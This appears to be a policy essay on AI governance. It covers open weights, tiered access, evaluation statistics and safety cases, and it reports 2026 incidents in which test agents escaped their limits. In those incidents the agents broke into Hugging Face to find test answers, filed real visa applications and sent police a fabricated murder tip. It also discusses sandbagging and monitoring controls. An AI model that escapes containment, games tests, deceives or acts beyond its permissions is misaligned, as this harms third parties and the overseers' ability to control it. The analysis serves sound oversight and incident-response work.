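In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should put most of their effort into resilience rather than nonproliferation. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so restricting the models would require extraordinary international enforcement. They add that restrictions would leave a few companies in control and many people dependent on the same few models.

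Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that safeguards inside a model can ever be the main defence, because the model lacks context. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketing department or a fraudster, and the text might be identical. An email filter or a bank is better placed to catch the fraud. They therefore favour measures such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and help for defenders who want to adopt AI, many of which would be useful even if their predictions about AI were wrong.

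By September 2026, AI agents had escaped their limits in several incidents at leading companies. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which they presented as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. In November they and Rishi Bommasani published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now took seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but still expected people and institutions to determine how quickly its effects were felt. They called societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

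Saxe, who works in cybersecurity, reaches a similar view. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that the debate should move beyond keeping the best models away from attackers, because they can already adapt open ones.

The strongest reply is that building resilience takes far too long for some dangers. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei gave biology as an example. A sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, but defending against the virus would take years even if everything went well. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but nobody can deliver a vaccine that quickly.

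A supporter of resilience can answer that making a virus takes laboratory skill, equipment and often synthetic DNA, and that governments can control the last two without restricting any model. These controls help only if they are in place before the model is public. Resilience and nonproliferation can work together over a period of months, because withholding a dangerous model gives people time to prepare for its successors. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger against nonproliferation as a permanent strategy, because an open model will probably catch up eventually, and a society that has relied on restriction alone won't be ready.

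### The dispute of 2026

In July 2026, reports emerged that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. According to Lawfare, one source told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobbied for bans on open models every three to five months. Lambert and Xu (2026) had warned in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that the order to Anthropic in June might be a prelude to wider restrictions.

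The industry letter of 24 July responded to this possibility. Its signatories include Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, which sell chips or computing power to people who run open models, and OpenAI and Google, whose best models are closed. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of the weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they reject prohibition, partly because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI's position was less settled than its signature suggests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* records that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned publicly on 17 August about open models with near-frontier cyber skills, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

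Anthropic didn't sign, but Amodei said in his statement for the company that it had never advocated a ban. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, which it could do without publishing anything. His secondary fear is misuse, which is unlikely to come from law-abiding American companies.

He proposed three measures instead:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China
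- acting against industrial-scale *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one
- requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed

He also rejected the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted testing to settle the matter.

Amodei is right that a ban on Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals, but it could protect the companies that obeyed it. *Red Lines* (2026) identifies at least seven Chinese developers of powerful open systems and treats them as a growing threat to national security. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier to hijack than American ones, and several wrote less secure code for some users than for others. A bank has good reason to avoid such a model. Security standards for bank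 software would address this more precisely than a ban on every Chinese model, and would also exclude insecure American ones.

The case against distillation is also weaker than some American companies suggest. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubted that copying could explain the performance of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model that Moonshot announced in July.

The Manhattan Institute proposes that Congress grant American AI companies a *safe harbour* from antitrust law if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent evaluation of its risks. The companies want the safe harbour so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The published models would give allies an American alternative and outside researchers more to inspect. The evaluators would become very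 important, because a company that had promised regular releases would want them to approve each one.

Export controls are a poor tool once weights are public. Khawam concludes that they can work only at the right chokepoints. An article in Just Security argues that they may buy time but can't determine who leads when developers everywhere share and adapt open models. A regulator can't control a file that thousands of people have already copied, but it can still control the chips used in training or a company's decision to publish.

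### China's position

Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and the argument that rivals publish anyway would then be obsolete. On 17 July President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, which some observers took as a promise to keep releasing weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi also called for security and controllability in the same speech. China has benefited considerably from open releases, which have put Chinese models into products around the world and attracted investors and talent to the companies. They also let foreign customers run the models on their own hardware at a time when American controls have made chips scarce in China.

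Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end the policy, because the government already monitors its domestic internet closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely trigger. Nine days before Xi's speech, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options included barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2026).

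On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists some outright prohibitions, including one on the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft doesn't cover technology that is already public, and that exporters of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. GLM-5.3 and its predecessors would therefore stay available, but Beijing could refuse to allow future releases. The ministry's stated concerns include systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves.

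The draft also exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. In June, by contrast, the United States had treated a foreigner's access to a model on an American company's servers as an export. The draft would let Chinese companies keep selling AI abroad while making it harder for them to give away the underlying technology.

In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later in October, CNAS interpreted the draft as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open models and considered the effects on countries that want AI of their own. Those countries have a lot at stake because many government projects build on open weights. They could keep the models they have already downloaded but might not get the next ones. Public consultation on the draft ended on 15 November. Its effect depends largely on how officials use the licensing power, which could be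 anything from a formality to a ban.

### Tiered access

Companies can also give different people different levels of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced two products that are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against cyber and biological misuse and is available to everyone. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for it.

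This works only because Anthropic runs both Fable and Mythos on its own servers, where it can check who is asking and apply the appropriate safeguards. If it published Fable's weights, it would also be publishing Mythos's, and users could try to remove any remaining safeguards. Similarly, Z.ai promised to reserve GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, but after it released the weights, it could enforce that promise only on its own service.

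A security analyst will like tiered access because it screens out hostile users, and an engineer will like it because the company can monitor the model and withdraw it. But it also excludes legitimate users who don't pass the screening, such as a volunteer who maintains widely used software but has no organisation to apply on their behalf. The company also decides who counts as trustworthy. Saxe prefers making strong cyber capabilities widely available in closed models and relying on monitoring to catch abuse.

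*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiered release for open models too, combined with technical safeguards and preparation by society. Since nobody can take published weights back, the tiers have to be successive, with trusted defenders getting the model first. Z.ai gave its security partners about two weeks of early access. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for four to five months before the weights of a comparable model were public.

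## What should testing a model establish?

Developers usually test a model before they release it. Security analysts want to learn from these tests what a capable person could do with the model, while safety engineers want to learn how often it will fail in its intended use.

A model can be both dangerous and unreliable. Suppose it breaks into a certain kind of server on one attempt in ten. A criminal who can try 30 times has a 96% chance of getting in (1 − 0.9³⁰), so the analyst will call the model dangerous. A security firm that runs the model once on each client's server will miss the flaw nine times out of ten, so the engineer will call it unreliable.

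### Capability evaluations

A *capability evaluation* measures the most that a model can do. For cyberattacks, it might go like this:

1. The testers choose a harm and a person who might cause it, such as a criminal with some programming skill who wants to take over a company's network.
2. They turn this into tasks with clear results, and the developer sets a threshold in advance, such as completing a whole attack without human help.
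3. They try to get the best possible performance out of the model. They give it tools and many attempts, and they often switch off its safeguards, since a real attacker may find a way around them.
4. They compare the results with what the same person could do using a search engine and existing software.
5. They switch the safeguards back on, and a red team tries to get past them.
6. If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards until they hold up well enough, or doesn't release the model.

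*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the last step as a pair of thresholds. When a measure of risk reaches one level, a measure of the safeguards has to reach another, and if it can't, the developer should pause.

One success shows that the model can do a task. Repeated failures are harder to interpret, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or too few attempts. The model may also have hidden its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

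The number of attempts affects the score too. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave its model 30 attempts at each challenge, while Google gave Gemini between 5 and 30, depending on the challenge's complexity. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a model will solve a challenge about 5% of the time with five attempts and about 26% of the time with thirty.

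### Safety cases

Khlaaf and West defend the traditional definition of a safety case, which is an argument, based on evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable when people use it for one stated purpose in one stated setting.

Suppose a clinic wants a language model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. The defined use might cover messages in English from adult patients, with a nurse reading every "routine" message within two hours. The clinic then lists the hazards. The model might label an urgent message as routine, the service might go down, or the nurses might come to trust the labels and stop reading carefully. A health authority sets the threshold, perhaps that the clinic overlooks no more than one urgent message in 10,000. The clinic must provide evidence that it has dealt with each hazard well enough to meet that threshold.

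Testing the whole arrangement directly would take about 30,000 urgent messages without a mistake. The clinic could instead show that the model mislabels fewer than 1 in 100 urgent messages, and that the nurses miss fewer than 1 in 100 of the mislabelled ones. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined rate below 1 in 10,000, and each test takes only about 300 trials without a mistake. But the nurses' test has to use the kind of message the model gets wrong. The model and the nurses might both miss a vague message about feeling "a bit off", so testing the nurses on typical urgent messages would overstate how well they catch the model's mistakes.

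People who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that supports their case. To counter this, engineers write down *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument, and must answer each one in the case.

According to Stelling and colleagues, a safety case for the most advanced models typically makes one of three arguments: the model can't do the harm, the safeguards would stop it, or the model is unlikely to try. A capability evaluation can supply evidence for the first argument, so the two methods can be used together.

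### What a clean test proves

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, statisticians conventionally solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the solution is close to p = 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the testers can say only that the rate is below about 0.1%. At that failure rate, a service handling a million requests a day would fail 1,000 times daily.

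Safety engineers grade protective systems, such as emergency shutdowns, by *safety integrity level* (SIL), which limits how often a system may fail when needed. The table gives the limits that Khlaaf and West list and the number of failure-free trials needed to demonstrate each one.

| Target | Failure rate must be below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10% | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1% | About 300 |
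| SIL 3 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |
| One in a million | 0.0001% | About 3 million |

Tests of an ordinary size are still worth doing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 prompts without a failure, which is fewer than the 520 in AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. Telling similar rates apart takes more prompts. Testers who start out thinking that rates of 0.5% and 1% are equally likely need 458 prompts without a failure before the odds reach ten to one in favour of the lower rate.

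All this assumes that the trials are representative, which is hard to ensure for a language model because it can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures about 5.5% of the time even at the setting that should make a model's answers least random. A prompt that fails at this rate has an 84% chance of passing three times in a row, so testers who try each prompt only a few times will miss many failures.

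Some published results also leave out the numbers readers need to calculate a bound. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* audits cases where developers reported zero or almost no failures. One result from OpenAI came from many runs of a single task, so it is weak evidence about other tasks. A 0% reported without the number of trials might even be a small percentage rounded down. The audit covered only one document per developer, so it can't show how common these problems are.

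### Why attackers are different

The failure rate in ordinary use is an average:

F = D(x₁)f(x₁) + D(x₂)f(x₂) + …

D(x) is the share of ordinary requests that take the form x, f(x) is the chance that the model fails on x, and F is the average failure rate across ordinary requests. A test with no failures puts an upper limit on F. But attackers choose x themselves, so they care about the largest value of f(x), which can be 100% even when F is tiny.

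A certain odd phrase might make a model fail every time, yet appear in only one ordinary request in 10 million. A test with 3,000 ordinary requests would then have a 0.03% chance of including it. The testers would almost certainly see no failures, and their bound of 0.1% on the failure rate for ordinary requests would be correct, but an attacker who discovered the phrase would succeed on every attempt.

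The reverse mistake is to conclude from one successful attack that the model is unreliable for everyone. Discovering the phrase doesn't change the failure rate of one in 10 million in ordinary use. Similarly, a single failure in 3,000 representative trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate only from 0.10% to 0.16%.

In practice the two groups of users overlap. Qi and colleagues note that some casual users try to provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun. If someone posts the odd phrase online and thousands of people try it, D changes, and the old test no longer represents ordinary use.

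### The charge of borrowed terms

Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of adopting the vocabulary of safety engineering while dropping the thresholds behind it. One of their examples is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which describes a target for the strength of safeguards "set based on a safety case". In traditional practice, someone other than the developer sets the target first, as Starr wanted for nuclear power, and the safety case shows that the system meets it. If a developer uses the safety case both to choose the target and to show that its model meets it, the public learns little from the result.

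They also criticise "affirmative cases", in which a developer argues that its model won't autonomously try to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Nobody has defined "undermine" or "catastrophe" precisely, or specified how unlikely these events have to be.

"Red-teaming" has also changed meaning. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation notices and how well it responds. In AI, the term usually means prompting a model for harmful outputs, and the developer then uses the results to improve its safeguards. Khlaaf and West think this is closer to what engineers call stress testing, except that engineers test against the requirements of a particular use. Without such requirements, a red team can't tell whether the number of problems it found is acceptable.

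The complaint about safety cases is the more serious of the two. A red team that finds a jailbreak has found a real flaw, whatever the exercise is called. But a regulator who reads "safety case" may reasonably assume that someone has compared the risk with a limit, even if no one has.

Aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements, and Khlaaf and West want the same for AI. The usual objection is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use to test against. People ask the same chatbot to write computer code, explain a tax form and plan a funeral, and no developer could list the hazards of every use. Khlaaf and West respond that aviation regulators don't certify vehicles in general either.

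This answer works well wherever somebody has chosen a use, as the clinic did, and especially for military systems, their main concern. They report that Israeli forces have used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, although such models are known to be poor at Arabic. An army can measure the error rate for that task and compare it with a limit.

Testing one use at a time doesn't cover misuse, however, because people who intend to commit fraud won't write a safety case. Somebody has to find out before a model's release what it could help such people do. Stelling and colleagues add that older industries became safer by learning from accidents, whereas some harms from AI might be irreversible, and new capabilities might arrive before the safeguards do. These are good reasons to run capability evaluations, but companies should still set a risk threshold.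 A company doesn't need to list a model's uses to state the highest yearly probability of a catastrophe that it will accept.

### What assessments of company frameworks found

Few AI companies come close to stating how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. They tended to use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

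Most of the frameworks also use phrases like "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, which leaves companies room to change their minds. Several measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models, so the whole industry could lower its standards together. Seven of the companies scored zero on internal audit, and most scored near zero on looking for unknown risks.

A company that adopted the best practices from across the 12 frameworks would still score only 54%. It would score 75% for governance, where companies can copy other industries, but 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. This suggests that gaps in the science are part of the problem, though the companies could clearly do better with what already exists.

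The assessors judged documents, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. They also took their criteria from an earlier proposal led by one of them, Siméon Campos, and a security analyst might have chosen different ones. Even so, the low scores on risk tolerance support Khlaaf and West's main complaint.

Anthropic's risk reports are closer to safety cases, since they use evidence to argue that the risk from its models is low. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the February report's argument about AI systems that automate AI research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about use of the model, and METR criticized its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating it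 completely.

### The METR redactions

The two traditions conflict most sharply over who may see the evidence. Safety engineers want other people to check it and learn from it, while security analysts worry about what an opponent could do with it.

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up its own research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR received internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR doesn't accept payment for this work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating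 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The redactions are more harmful because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside researchers can't check whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

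Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had published a different review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing. But the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they had much less to reveal. A review may have no redactions simply because the reviewers saw nothing very sensitive.

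The public version of a company's claims can also be more definite than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a true figure above 2 plausible. The difference mattered because the company had an early-warning threshold for such acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

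Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in September that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Scientists could then form their own views and judge how good the investigators are, and companies could copy one another's safety methods.

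That last benefit depends on rivals learning from what a company publishes, which is awkward for Anthropic's position. As with nuclear weapons, some information is safer to share than the rest. A method for monitoring AI agents may be like the two-person rule, which officials could explain to a rival without giving much away. Detailed evidence about what speeds up AI research is more like the advanced locks, because the facts people need to judge the danger are the same ones others could use to move faster.

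Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the secrecy protects the public. Information that speeds up a reckless competitor could make everyone less safe, but a company would also want to hide it for commercial reasons, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full report. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in a letter on 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, giving both safety and commercial reasons. White accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and calls this "a trade-off".

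### Secret tests and published assurance

Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day and asked for a confidential copy of the evidence by 11 December. Byrne argued that a committee that has to scrutinise the risks should see the evidence even if it is too commercially sensitive to publish. Mowshowitz similarly suggested that the US Congress should want to see the full report.

Governments already do some testing confidentially. In a written answer of 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), a Foreign Office minister said that the AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before their release. Officials can use classified knowledge of weapons in such tests, and they can report a serious weakness to the developer without showing criminals how to exploit it. Companies may also reveal more to testers who won't publish what they learn.

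The drawback of secret testing is that outsiders cannot tell a good test from a bad one. Researchers could consider METR's objections to Anthropic's February survey because METR published them. If METR had sent its review only to a ministry, researchers would have had to trust the ministry's judgement, and ministers who want AI investment have reasons to be reassuring.

For many tests, a government could publish the threshold, how it chose the trials, and the numbers of trials and failures, while keeping the successful attacks secret. Readers could then work out the 3/n bound without learning how to attack the model. The UK institute also plans to publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, which could help outsiders judge its methods even when they can't see its results.

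This would not have solved the problem with the METR report, because the numbers themselves were sensitive. In such cases, the best option is probably to disclose the data confidentially to a committee. Its members would need expert help to interpret the data, and they could tell the public whether they agreed with METR but could not fully explain why.

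## Is a misbehaving AI agent a fault or an adversary?

In 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, broke into or interfered with outside systems while developers were testing them, though nobody had told them to. A safety engineer would look for the fault that allowed this, and a security analyst would look for an opponent. Neither approach fully fits, because an agent, unlike faulty equipment, can search for a second way out after somebody blocks the first, and because no person wanted the harm.

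### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got online, left one another messages and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, to look for answers to the test.

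| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with a task it can't complete offline tries to reach the internet and fails |
| Late May | Agents get online, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, but they advise that it needn't stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, staff revoke the agents' access, repair the system and resume testing |
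| 8 July | Agents find another way onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face |

OpenAI took eight days to detect the break-in, and one of its teams had seen warning signs nearly eight weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data.

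Much of the intrusion did not even help the agents cheat. Most of them already had the correct answers. Some had read online that the test also checked how an agent reached its answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes less serious cases. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. One dates from May and the other 19 from August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic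 Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

In another case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent in a tip. It claimed to remember someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police on 7 October, almost twelve weeks after the tip. The police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)), but they still objected to the delay.

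Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, which fits what the two agencies found. It is harder to judge how often its models behave this way. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed and the share of runs affected.

Anthropic had already disclosed four more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and it was connected to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of these cases. The search missed the fourth, which happened in January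 and came to light only in August.

### Looking for the fault

An engineer investigating the police tip would start with the instructions and find a specification error. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company. The visa case looks more like a containment error, because an agent that needed only a practice form could also reach the real one.

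Root-cause analysis also explains much of the Hugging Face case. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up on a task that seemed impossible. OpenAI now plans to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. It also found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. If that figure is even roughly right, ordinary design choices greatly affect this behaviour.

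This approach holds the developer responsible, including its managers. The staff who dealt with the outage in early July didn't know what another team had seen in May, and an engineer of Leveson's school would count that as a cause in its own right. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports a similar view among many security specialists, who thought basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. OpenAI's Kai Chen blamed a combination of weak controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected.

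After closing the agents' route to the internet, OpenAI restarted the test on 7 July, and the agents had a new route the next day. Some of them ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier route was open. Engineers who repair a mechanical fault, such as a leaking valve, don't usually have to plan for the equipment to search for a way around the repair.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left Claude Mythos 5 connected to the internet during a hacking exercise, as was the institute's normal practice at the time. The model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The connection can be called a design error, and AISI has since changed its practice. But developers can't rely on keeping agents offline forever, because customers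 want agents that can use the internet.

Those who see misbehaviour as a fault can answer that the fault lies in the training. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during one training run, and that the training then reinforced them. Training is probably the right place to look, but that makes the engineer's job much harder, because nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights, and so there is no defective part to replace.

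### Treating the model as an insider

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposes a defence that doesn't depend on finding the cause. Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, compares a model to a powerful employee. Companies restrict such people "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because anyone with access to important systems can make a mistake or fall under someone else's control. A company should therefore do the following with a model:

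- give it only the access that its work requires
- record its actions where it can't alter the record
- keep the controls outside the model, so that it can't tamper with them
- assume from the start that an attacker has compromised it
- make sure that an authorised person can stop it in the middle of a task

These measures would have helped in every case above. An agent without access to live websites can't file a visa application on one, no matter what its instructions leave out. Anthropic has in effect adopted part of this advice by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that blocks an attempt to escape a test before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

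The comparison with employees has limits. An employer can check a recruit's history and threaten to dismiss or prosecute anyone who steals, but the equivalent for a model is unclear. A two-person rule also works less well with two copies of one model, because they share the same flaws. Nadella's answer is to make no model responsible for checking its own work.

Copies don't always act alike, though. Some of OpenAI's agents found the messages about Hugging Face and refused to join in. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another agent hesitated over an unauthorised step until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it took as permission. The refusals did little good because the other agents carried on, which is a good reason to put controls outside the model.

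Nadella makes the organisation that uses a model responsible for what the model does, whatever assurances the developer gave. This is easy to apply to OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal tests, where the developer and the user were the same company. It is harder to apply to the AISI case, because AISI chose to leave internet access on but only Anthropic could change how the model had learned to behave. If the user carries all the responsibility, the developer has less reason to fix the model. Nadella sets aside "the hard problem of alignment", so his proposal can contain a badly behaved agent but doesn't make the next one behave better. Microsoft also sells security software to the companies that would need the controls he proposes, although the case for those controls doesn't depend on who sells them.

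### The US government's category

In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test advanced agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* defines a *control incident* as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by the operator. The limits may be explicit or implicit, and may define the task or preserve human oversight. The definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the organisation. A *near miss* is an event that didn't become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

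One event can be both a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, and a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or information is the target. The agencies count an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, they don't treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident.

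| Event | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Yes | Agents broke out of the test (Hugging Face also suffered a cybersecurity incident) |
| Visa applications | Probably | The agent left the practice form for the real one |
| False police tip | Unclear | The instructions banned destructive submissions but not forms |
| Failed attempt to get online on 8 May | Probably a near miss | The barrier held, but agents got past it within weeks |
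| An agent obeys commands hidden by a criminal | No | An attacker directed the action |

The guidance draws on both traditions. Under it, operators should state clearly what a task includes, which would have helped with the police tip. They should also design controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities" ("SI" means AI). That assumption is adversarial, but it concerns agents' behavior rather than their intentions. The guidance lists operators' duties but leaves open who is to blame when an agent breaks its limits.

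A weakness of the definition is that it depends on limits the operator chose, so a careless operator who sets hardly any will have few control incidents to report. The word "implicit" is presumably there to prevent this, but somebody has to decide what the operator implied. Most people would say that a request to test web pages doesn't permit lying to murder detectives, but other cases will be less obvious.

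Excluding attackers also creates a problem when agents influence one another. The agent that waited for "GO" acted on an instruction from another agent that was itself out of bounds. If the agent that gave the instruction counts as an "adversarial source", the actions of the agent that followed it fall outside the definition. The agencies can't have meant this, since they wrote the definition to cover groups of agents, but the wording allows it.

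The victim also usually cannot tell which category applies. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI told it whose agents were involved. Hugging Face had to shut out the intruder either way, and only OpenAI had the records to show that no person had ordered the attack. The new category is therefore more useful for learning from an incident than for responding to one.

### Intent or search?

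Security scholars use the word "threat" for something that has both the intent and the ability to cause harm. OpenAI's agents clearly had the ability, but their goal, as far as anyone can tell, was to pass a test. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued a benchmark so aggressively that it broke into another company. By the scholars' definition, the agents were a hazard rather than a threat.

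Defending against misbehaving AI agents still requires adversarial methods, because those methods depend more on search than on malice. The minimax rule assumes that something will try many attacks and find the one that works, whether out of hatred or to raise a test score.

The usual estimates of failure also become unreliable when agents search for a way out. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 agents, each with a 0.5% chance of finding a way out of its test. If they work independently, about five will escape. If they can leave one another messages, the first to find the hole can tell the other 999. The chance that at least one finds it is over 99% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰), so the developer should plan for all 1,000 to escape, even though its estimate for a single agent was correct.

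The choice of remedy does depend on what the agent is searching for. Suppose an agent with an impossible task scores 1 for a correct answer and has a 30% chance of finding one if it breaks into another company.

| Action | Expected score | Expected score if stopping honestly earns 0.5 | Harm to others |
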